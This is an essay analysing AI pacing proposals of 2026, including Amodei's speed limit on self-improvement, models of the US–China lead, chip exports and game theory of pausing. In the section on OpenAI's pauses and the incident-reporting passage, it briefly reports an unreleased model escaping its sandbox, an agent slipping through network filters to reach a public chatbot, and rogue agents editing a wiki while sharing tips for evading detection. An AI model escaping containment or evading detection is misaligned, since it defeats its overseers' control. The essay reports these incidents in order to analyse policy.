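3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with employee-like access check that safety practices work as the company describes them.
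4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** For a set period, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing.** An agency blocks the training or deployment of models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

The last two elements both limit pace. The pacing element requires approval, so how much it slows development depends on whether models pass the tests. In September Amodei had also suggested limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. The speed limit applies even to a model that passes every test. Testing and auditing includes the power to stop training, so Parekh thinks that it and the pacing element together come close to a license to train, even though testing and auditing looks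 like a safety minimum.

### How much the speed limit would slow a developer

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the proposed waiting period. It would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could increase it substantially. A developer would not lose all of that time, because it could continue its research with the previous model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *W* days sets the developer back by

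*W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

With a 90-day wait, a developer loses about eight days of research progress if the new model speeds up research by 10%, 30 days if it speeds it up by half, and 60 days if it triples the speed. The speed limit therefore slows developers only a little while each model adds little to research, but much more if recursive self-improvement takes off. That suits a rule meant to keep self-improvement from running out of control.

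Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that during that time the company won't use a new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable, although safety and security teams can use it. If a new model sped up research by half, the wait would set Anthropic back less than five days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

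Häggström, who thinks the companies should stop altogether, finds 14 days absurdly short. If self-improving AI takes six generations to pass beyond human control, and nothing advances during each wait, six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days. By the same calculation, the proposed law would delay it by 360 to 540 days, and an agency could add more. Häggström's assumption that nothing advances favors Amodei, since research with older models would continue.

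Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Unexpectedly, this demand for reciprocity applies to companies in the same country that are within a few months of Anthropic in AI development, so a federal law could provide the guarantee without a treaty.

### Foreign rivals in the November outline

Amodei asks Congress to protect the American lead over China with tighter export controls and three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, alongside the domestic rules. This approach does not rely on reciprocity. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers concerns about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain it, has to weigh the danger of losing ground against the need for safety, and has a large enough lead to take reasonable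 precautions. Parekh adds that Amodei also intends the five principles for state laws and those of other countries. A foreign government could therefore adopt them, but American rules would not depend on its doing so.

Whether this works depends on the size of the lead. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that it is rarely more than six to twelve months. If a 90-day wait set development back by the full 90 days, it would use up a quarter to a half of that lead, but at a 50% research speedup it would use up only a twelfth to a sixth. The wait would recur with every significantly more capable model, though export controls might slow China in the meantime. Leicht also thinks the American lead is large enough, and that Congress and the executive branch could be willing to constrain AI progress soon, with or without a deal.

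Amodei still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development was impossible. But the pacing element could still produce a halt. If safety research stalled while capabilities approached the next threshold, the agency would have to block every model that reached it. Amodei's rejection of a halt is consistent with his support for thresholds only if safety research can keep up with capabilities. His belief that it can is also why he thinks slowing down is worthwhile.

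### Whether safety minimums prepare for limits

Some supporters of safety minimums value them partly because they could make a later slowdown possible. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July likewise asked for tools to slow development, not for a slowdown. A government can accept this request without giving up any lead, because the tools don't slow development until someone uses them.

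Leicht argues for building such tools early because he expects the speed of AI progress to alarm politicians eventually. If no careful method is available by then, they may shut down a company or two, ban the deployment of new models, or simply tell chief executives that recursive self-improvement is illegal. Preparation would give them better choices, though it might also make them more willing to act.

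Embedded evaluators are the best candidate for a safety minimum that prepares for limits on pace. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise to pace development. An evaluator with staff-level access can see whether a company keeps a new model away from capabilities research for 14 days, which an outsider who tests only the released model cannot. The practice has also gained support quickly, and in September the White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry.

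Relying on evaluators has two problems even within one country. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that bank supervisors, whom Amodei takes as a model, are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. Anthropic invited its evaluators voluntarily, and they can embarrass the company but not fine it. A federal law could solve this problem. Leicht raises the harder problem that if AI systems rapidly build their successors, neither safety experts nor embedded evaluators may understand what is happening. Evaluators are therefore probably more reliable at checking that a company observes a waiting period than at judging whether a new model is safe.

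An evaluator at Anthropic can't see what DeepSeek is doing. At most, the evaluator can provide evidence that the American side is keeping its promise. That evidence has some value, since China would also need assurance before it agreed to slow down, but Beijing would have to trust someone an American company chose. A mutual limit would need people or instruments with comparable access in both countries.

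Security rules also prepare for limits, because a developer that stops at a certain capability loses less if others can't steal the model it already has. Anthropic is using part of its six-week delay to protect the next model's weights. It has moved its most sensitive models to restricted computing clusters and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic already had a strong interest in protecting its models, so the number of issues suggests that weaker requirements, such as a duty to describe one's security, would leave many problems unfixed. Security can also conflict with verification, because any inspector with access to a model could leak it, and a spy could use an inspector's account.

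Incident reports might persuade rivals as well as domestic legislators. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack, which involved its own models, gave Amodei, who leads another company, one of his two reasons for slowing down. But companies don't voluntarily disclose every incident. Nolan reports that OpenAI kept quiet about an earlier episode in which rogue agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and exchanged tips there for evading detection. Researchers found out later. A legal duty to report such episodes would give other companies and governments more to learn from.

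Amodei notes that the White House has also taken steps to establish an incident hotline with China. The hotline would let each government warn the other, but a warning might not persuade either to slow development.

The record so far does not show that safety minimums caused the demand for limits. Amodei supported disclosure laws first and limits on pace later, which is the order to be expected if the argument is right. But the reasons he gives in September are faster progress and a hack, and he does not credit any report filed under SB 53, so the laws may have made little difference to his change of mind.

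### The case against starting with safety minimums

Some advocates of a slowdown worry that safety minimums use up political will. Legislators have limited time for AI, and after passing a modest law they can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem. The House proposal to override state AI laws for three years offers some support for this view, since it shows how a national minimum could displace stricter state rules. Amodei and Mowshowitz want federal law to leave states free to go further, and they want companies that comply with it to remain liable for the harm they cause.

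Experience in the states suggests that modest laws do not exhaust interest in stronger ones. Demands grew after California passed SB 53, as the Illinois audit duty and OpenAI's request for a stronger law show. According to Parekh, Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation for the Congress that meets in January. However, alarming incidents probably did more than the modest laws to sustain this interest.

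Another objection is that safety minimums legitimize racing. A company that has tested its models, published a framework and admitted evaluators can present itself as responsible while it builds more capable systems. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy a successful company's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He acknowledges that the strategy works better for a leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and he considers those practices far from adequate. Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

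Anthropic's shares rose on the November news of the delay, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and Parekh puts the rise at about 8% in early trading. A critic could infer that caution has become good publicity for a company that is still racing, while a supporter could infer that investors will tolerate a real delay, which would make further ones easier. One morning's share price isn't enough to tell which is right, since investors may have reacted to other news or expected the delay to cost little.

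OpenAI responded within hours. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the company as echoing the call for guardrails. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards are shown to work. According to Parekh, they named no waiting period, government role or means of enforcement. This is some evidence that example and public pressure can move a competitor toward limits, but a company that wanted credit for caution and freedom to continue would probably also make a promise without enforcement.

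These criticisms apply mainly to companies that regulate themselves. A law that requires evaluators at every frontier company does not reward the leader for staying ahead, because its followers have to admit them too. The law could still make racing look safe if voters mistake compliance for safety. Leicht, who argues for pacing, thinks slower progress might spare the industry a crackdown close to nationalization. People who want AI to advance would see that as a benefit of acting early, while those who want it to stop might see a lost opportunity.

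## What a country loses by slowing down alone

A country that is ahead can slow down for a while without losing its lead, and how long depends partly on where the follower's progress comes from. Some of it comes from the follower's own research, and the rest comes from diffusion, which is the spread of the leader's advances through publication, copying or theft. If the leader stops advancing, the follower has less and less to copy. The catch-up time, which is the number of months the leader could stand still before the follower drew level, can therefore be longer than the raw lead.

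Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this idea mathematically in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Most of the paper is about the monitoring that a mutual pause would need, but it starts with a leader that restrains itself alone.

### How a follower catches a leader that has stopped

In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*, every month. Diffusion also closes a fixed share, *δ*, of the gap *G* between the two countries. In a month the follower therefore advances by

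*a* + *δG*

If the follower has stayed a constant gap of *G*₀ behind the leader, the raw lead is *G*₀/(*a* + *δG*₀) months when the leader halts.

1. At first the follower moves as fast as before, because the gap is still wide and there is plenty to copy.
2. As the gap closes, diffusion fades.
3. Just before the follower draws level, almost nothing is left to copy and it advances by its own research alone.

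The gap reaches zero after ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *u* = *δG*₀/*a* is diffusion divided by own research at the moment of the halt. Dividing this catch-up time by the raw lead gives

catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

If the raw lead is six months and there is no diffusion, the follower needs exactly six months to catch up. If *u* is 1, diffusion and the follower's own research contribute equally, the ratio of catch-up time to raw lead is 1.39, and the follower needs about 8.3 months. If *u* is 3.9, diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress, the ratio is 4.9 × 1.59 / 3.9, or 2.0, and the follower needs about 12 months.

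The extra time from fading diffusion comes at the end of the halt. With *u* at 3.9, the follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and takes another six to close the rest. In a short halt, the leader therefore loses almost as much of its lead as it would if diffusion did not fade. After one month, the follower has closed 16% of the gap, compared with 17% without fading.

The same equations imply that a leader can regain the lead it loses in a short halt. If it restarts at its old speed, the follower has less to copy than before the halt and falls behind again until the gap returns to its old size. The leader regains half of the lost lead in about five months if *u* is 3.9, and in about eight if *u* is 1. This supports Arbel and Tokson's view that leads matter less than people think, but only if nothing decisive happens while the gap is narrow.

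Gan's numbers, including the 12-month catch-up time, are scenario inputs, not measurements. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a raw lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly 12 months, and Gan calculated what share of the follower's progress would have to come from diffusion for the two to be consistent. That share is 94% for a four-month lead, 80% for six months and 58% for eight. The model gives good reason to think that catch-up time exceeds the raw lead, but it doesn't show that the United States could safely stop for a year.

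### How slowly the leader can go

Most proposals would slow development without stopping it. Gan shows that a follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. Diffusion from the leader helps the follower catch up, but it vanishes when the two are level, and then only the follower's own research could put it ahead. If the leader advances more slowly than the follower's own research would, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader reaches the end of the race first.

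If the follower was keeping pace before the slowdown, the threshold is 1/(1 + *u*) of the leader's former speed. That is half if *u* is 1 and about a fifth if *u* is 3.9.

A leader above the threshold can still lose most of its safety margin. If it permanently halves its speed and *u* is 3.9, the gap shrinks to 37% of its former size and stays there, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to about seven. If *u* is 1, half speed is exactly the threshold, so the follower never overtakes but the gap shrinks toward zero. The same permanent slowdown can therefore leave a country comfortably ahead or barely ahead, depending on *u*, which nobody has measured.

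Gan also builds a fuller model, in which research accelerates as AI improves and compute doubles every six months. It covers the period from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader uses half of its compute for capabilities research and gets through this period in 18 months. The leader can reduce that share to about 0.86% and stay ahead. If it reduces the share to 0.5% and uses 25% of its compute for safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

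The required share is so small because of two assumptions: the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability level, and quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress.

Falling behind need not be permanent either. In this version, a leader that pauses for 36 months while the follower races loses its lead after 12 months but still finishes first, in month 39.6. It recovers because the follower has nobody to copy once it is in front, and because the leader restarts with three years of additional compute. The leader then loses only the time it spends behind. Being behind for that time would matter a great deal if the rival could use its advantage to do lasting harm, for instance by disabling the leader's data centers, but much less if the advantage were mainly commercial.

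### Domestic rules while the follower races

A country slows down to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but a rule that makes its own developers safer may not make the world safer if a rival keeps racing. Gan compares several rules that the leader might adopt alone. The "compute floor" limits pace, despite its name, because it fixes the shares of compute that go to capabilities and safety research for the whole period and keeps the capabilities share small. The "safety floor," which is narrower than a safety minimum in general, raises the share of compute used for safety research to 25% and takes the extra compute from customers.

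The table gives the probability of a global catastrophe under each rule. One column assumes the first country to finish ends the danger for both, for example by using its AI to neutralize the other country's. The other column assumes each country remains dangerous until it finishes.

| Rule in the leading country | Shortest catch-up time at any point | Catastrophe, if the first to finish ends the danger | Catastrophe, if each country must finish |
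|---|---|---|---|
| None (both race) | 9.9 months | 80% | 99% |
| Safety floor, 25% of compute | 9.9 months | 57% | 99% |
| Compute floor, 5% capabilities and 25% safety | 4.5 months | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, compute moved to safety research | 0 | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, compute moved to customers | 0 (loses the lead) | 71% | 96% |
| Research must use older models | 3.9 months | 87% | 97% |
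| Monthly risk ceiling | 1.5 months | 97% | 99% |

Two rules raise global risk when a rival is racing and the first country to finish ends the danger. A monthly risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the estimated danger below a set level. The other rule, which Gan calls an R&D-model lag, makes developers do their research with the model they had some months earlier. Considered without a rival, the ceiling cuts the risk from the leader's own models from 75% to 65%, and the lag cuts it to 68%. With a rival racing, the ceiling raises global risk from 80% to 97%, and the lag raises it to 87%.

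Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability range, which a leader at full speed crosses in about three months. A ceiling or a lag slows the leader most during that stretch, so the follower, which learns about safety half as fast, can catch up and run equally powerful models. The follower accounts for 13 percentage points of global risk in the race, 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the lag. A compute floor does better because it spreads the delay over the whole period and devotes five times as much of the compute to safety research.

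Amodei's proposed speed limit, with its wait of 60 to 90 days, resembles the lag, so Gan's result is a reason to worry about it, though a weak one. In the column where each country must finish, the lag reduces risk slightly and the ceiling leaves it almost unchanged. The harm therefore depends on the idea that a quick American finish would make Chinese AI safe, which Gan describes as an assumption. The probabilities also start from the AI Futures Project's judgment that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which many people would consider far too high.

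Some results depend less on the exact inputs. A pause helps much more if the leader uses it to do safety research than to sell more AI services. The leader can also slow down too much. A compute floor that leaves only 0.85% for capabilities research barely keeps the leader ahead and leaves global risk at 67%, nearly all of it from the follower. If the leader has no rival, Gan's calculation favors cutting capabilities research to 0.06% of compute.

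The safety floor supports the first premise of the common view, that a country gives up little by adopting safety minimums. In Gan's model, the floor cuts the risk from 80% to 57% without shortening the catch-up time, because the compute it requires is diverted from serving customers and capabilities research continues unchanged. But compute in the model grows at the same rate however developers use it. In reality, a company with fewer chips for its customers earns less and may buy fewer chips later.

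### How large the American lead is

The most recent public evidence on the raw lead compares open-weight models with proprietary ones, which users can reach only through the developer. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best proprietary ones are American, so the comparison roughly measures the gap between the two countries.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days before the release of a model's weights a publicly available proprietary model first matched or beat its score on a common index. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It still led the open-weight models on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. At release, DeepSeek's R1 had been 130 days behind and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 95 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's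 Ergo, was 177 days behind in December.

Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the research organization Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models at about four months. Mozilla, which promotes open software, gets 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete.

Estimates of the trend are less reliable. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June 2026, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the gap would close on the date in the title. Dborin did not believe this result, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. Raschka's comparison, dated the same day as Dborin's, put the gap at three months. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026)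 warn against using one set of benchmarks to compare models from different years, because every benchmark reflects the period when it was designed.

All of these figures leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Anthropic's pause on general releases makes this more likely because its best models now appear late in public rankings. Amodei, who can see some of those models, estimates the lead at up to six to twelve months. He also has a reason to give a high figure, because his argument for slowing down depends on the lead being large enough to give some of it up. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too.

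Gan's formula turns each estimate into a catch-up time:

| Raw lead | No diffusion | *u* = 1 | *u* = 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.2 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8.3 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 16.6 months | 24 months |

If the public rankings are right, the United States could stop for perhaps three to eight months before China caught up. That is long enough for every American developer to join the six-week delay Anthropic has chosen, but not for the extra year or two Amodei would like for studying current models.

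### How much China learns from American models

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is one important channel of diffusion. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other records and found that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

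In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said this method appeals to developers who are short of compute because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it many times.

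People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its answer, since American officials want grounds for tighter controls and Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

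Neither answer determines *u*. If diffusion supplied more than half of China's progress, *u* would be above 1. But diffusion could be large even if distillation contributed little, because Chinese engineers also learn from American papers, from products and from knowing that an approach works, as DeepSeek did with o1. The records mostly describe small models trained on the outputs of older American ones, so they provide little evidence of how Moonshot or DeepSeek build their best systems.

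The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. That dependence is why Gan's follower slows down when the leader halts. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, so a Chinese developer might have to do the hardest part of catching up by itself.

American developers also draw on Chinese work. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers that build products on Chinese open models. In Gan's model, only the follower copies, so the original leader would learn nothing from the follower even after falling behind. In practice, an American developer that fell behind could download the Chinese model that beat it, as long as Chinese companies kept publishing their weights.

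How quickly AI capabilities spread to rivals also depends on whether a rule delays release or training. A Chinese developer can't distill a model that nobody outside an American company can use. A required wait before release may therefore slow the Chinese developer too, although it costs the American company sales. But a pause in training leaves existing models on the market for anyone to copy.

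### How chip exports change the lead

A follower's own research depends heavily on compute. Gan's follower does as much research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, which corresponds to the United States having about 60 times as much compute. Estimates for China give the United States a much smaller advantage. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports 2025 projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips to China.

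The results of Gan's model depend heavily on these ratios. The table assumes that the two countries are equally good at turning compute into research, that China is six months behind, and that it was keeping pace before the United States halted. The figures for the 31-fold and 10-fold ratios come from applying Gan's equations.

| American compute advantage | Speed of China's own research, relative to America's | Catch-up time for a six-month lead |
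|---|---|---|
| About 60-fold (Gan's main scenario) | 13% | 12 months |
| 31-fold | 18% | about 11 months |
| 10-fold | 32% | about 8.6 months |
| 2-fold | 71% | 6 months |

With the tenfold compute advantage that most of this debate assumes, a six-month lead would give the United States closer to nine months than twelve. Chip sales that reduced the advantage to twofold would take away another two and a half months and probably shorten the raw lead too. By Alexander's rule that tenfold compute is worth one to two years, that reduction would set the United States back 8 to 17 months, compared with three to six days for a safety law that adds 2% to training costs.

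That rule of thumb also suggests that diffusion is substantial. A tenfold advantage should put China one to two years behind, but it is only three to five months behind in the public rankings. Copying is the obvious explanation, although skilled Chinese engineering, rented foreign compute or benchmarks that overstate Chinese models' abilities could each explain part of the difference.

American policy has changed since those projections. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a new rule on AI chip exports. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that it puts much more scrutiny on sales to third-party data centers in other countries. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, lists Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil as the countries where exports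 will newly need a license. The rule is meant to stop Chinese customers from getting compute by using data centers there remotely, without any chip entering China. It took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Singapore and Malaysia were also the main smuggling routes that Alexander described, so good enforcement could raise the ratio for new compute from 10-fold toward 31-fold. It is too early to know whether it will. The ratio for total compute would change more slowly, because China keeps the chips it already has.

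Chip controls slow the follower's own research, and protection against copying slows diffusion. Both lengthen the catch-up time, and which works better again depends on *u*. For a six-month lead with *u* at 3.9, a 10% cut in either the follower's own research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months. With *u* at 1, the cut in research still adds about 0.6 months, but the cut in diffusion adds only about 0.2. The less China depends on American advances, the more a country that wants time to slow down has to rely on chip controls.

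### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models twice in 2026, without waiting for its competitors. The first pause came in August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where developers train and test models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face hack and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" threshold in the company's safety framework.

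The September pause was broader. On 20 September, during a training task that was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, an agent found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that training run and then all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed a fix and tested the system further. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed on 1 October with new safeguards and no internet access for frontier training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes layered protections, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release.

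These pauses show that a leading developer can stop frontier work and restart it within days, and that it will do so alone when its own containment fails. Competitive pressure therefore doesn't rule out every unilateral pause. If all American developers had stopped for the same 11 days and lost 11 full days of progress, a 93-day lead would have shrunk by about 12%.

OpenAI's pauses provide little evidence of what a country would lose in a longer national slowdown. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other American developers kept working, so the country's lead did not depend on OpenAI. The pauses can't explain why Moonshot's lag fell from 95 days with Kimi K3 to 64 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Raschka measured the newer model against one of Anthropic's. OpenAI also knew that it could resume once it had repaired a specific fault, whereas a country that paused until researchers understood how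 to control more capable models would have no such end point.

OpenAI had a specific fault to repair, but it was still hard to know when to restart training. Three weeks after it resumed, two groups of outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system.

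## How catastrophe risk changes the case for slowing alone

A country can lose its whole lead by slowing down and still be better off if the slowdown prevents a catastrophe. The prisoner's dilemma leaves out this possibility because in that game each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Whether two countries are in that position depends on how dangerous the technology is. Gan, whose model supplied the catch-up times above, also sets out a small game in which the danger is an explicit number, so we can change it and see how this affects the argument.

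### Four payoffs

In the game, two countries each decide whether to pause or advance. Each values survival at *Y* and strategic control, roughly the ability to set terms for the other, at an additional *Z*. They share control equally if both pause or both advance, but a country that advances while its rival pauses takes all of it. A catastrophe destroys everything either country values. Its probability is *p*₀ if both pause, *p*₁ if one advances and *p*₂ if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by *c*, and pausing lowers it by *d*.

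Gan sets *Y* at 1 and *Z* at 4. The three probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. One country's payoffs are then:

| Outcome | Formula | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | (1 − *p*₀)(*Y* + *Z*/2) − *d* | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival doesn't answer | (1 − *p*₁)(*Y* + *Z*) − *c* | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both advance | (1 − *p*₂)(*Y* + *Z*/2) − *c* | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
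| It waits while the rival advances | (1 − *p*₁)*Y* − *d* | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

A country does better by advancing, whether its rival pauses (3.2 versus 2.5) or advances (1.0 versus 0.6). Both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each, though each would get 2.5 if both paused. Gan assumes this ordering of payoffs for most of the analysis, and acknowledges that there is no evidence for choosing the values of *Y* and *Z*.

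### How more risk changes the game

The first row below repeats Gan's numbers. The other rows, which are not in Gan's paper, use the same formulas and change only the catastrophe probability.

| *p*₁ (one advances) | *p*₂ (both advance) | Advance alone | Both pause | Both advance | Wait alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Chicken |
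| 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Assurance game |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Pausing is always best |

Chicken is named after a dare in which two drivers speed toward each other. The one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves, both die. When *p*₂ rises to 0.6, the payoff from a race falls to 0.4 × 3 − 0.8 = 0.4, less than the 0.6 a country gets by pausing while its rival races. Each country now does best to pause if its rival races but still does best to advance if its rival pauses, so each wants the other to stop. A country does better by advancing if it thinks the rival has more than a 22% chance of pausing. Both governments also have a reason to sound reckless, because either can gain by convincing the other that it will never slow down.

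When *p*₁ rises to 0.4, advancing alone yields 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, less than the 2.5 from a mutual pause, so neither country gains by cheating. But if the rival advances and *p*₂ is 0.5, racing yields 0.5 × 3 − 0.8 = 0.7, while waiting yields only 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to do what the other does. A country therefore pauses if it thinks the rival is at least 50% likely to pause, and otherwise races.

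In the last row, a race yields 0.3 × 3 − 0.8 = 0.1, and pausing is better whatever the rival does. More generally, pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival when *p*₁ is at least 0.34, and to a racing rival when *p*₂ is at least (1.4 + *p*₁)/3.

A country that waits alone gives up all strategic control in every row. Against a racing rival, waiting is a mistake in the first and third rows and the right choice in the other two. Slowing alone can therefore be rational even though it gives up ground.

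Even in the last row, pausing alone raises the country's payoff only from 0.1 to 0.4, while a mutual pause would raise it to 2.5. Most of the difference comes from strategic control, but the rival's program also carries a 40% chance of catastrophe, which pausing alone does not reduce. So a country willing to pause alone still has much to gain from an agreement.

These results depend heavily on the cost of development. In Gan's numbers, a country saves 0.6 by pausing, more than half the value it places on survival. If advancing cost no more than pausing, all four rows would be prisoner's dilemmas. Pausing would then be the best reply to a racing rival only once *p*₂ reached 73% (with *p*₁ at 0.2) or 80% (with *p*₁ at 0.4). A government that expects AI to earn back its costs would need to think catastrophe about that likely before it paused alone.

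Few people in public life think the risk is that high. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who personally puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. A risk of 10% or even 25% leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma. In Gan's own scenario, a full race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, and a leader would rather keep waiting than answer a rival's advance. After about six months of safety research, the risk falls enough that answering is again the better choice, so safety research can bring the dilemma back.

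The two governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose Washington believes the numbers in the last row and Beijing believes those in the first. Washington pauses, Beijing advances, and Washington ends up with a rival in control and, by its own estimate, a 40% chance of catastrophe. Smith concludes that safety advocates have to make both China and American skeptics properly scared.

### Models of races for risky technology

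In Gan's model, countries can only pause or advance, but a developer can also choose how many precautions to take while racing. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to a losing team, where *e* is that team's enmity toward the winner. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

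The danger also depends on *μ*, the range over which the teams' capabilities vary. If *μ* is 1, a team can gain as much by dropping every precaution as by going from the bottom of the range to the top. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
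| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous here, and so does information, since teams without it take the fewest risks in every row. When teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to the maximum of 1, so two evenly matched enemies take no precautions. A larger lead lets the winner take more precautions, much as Amodei wants the United States to use its lead to slow down.

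In that model, the most capable project is certain to win if it is no more careful than the others. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck affect who wins. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners does more to improve the chance of winning. Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published key results. Once American officials became confident that a bomb was feasible, funding and secrecy increased, and safety got relatively less attention.

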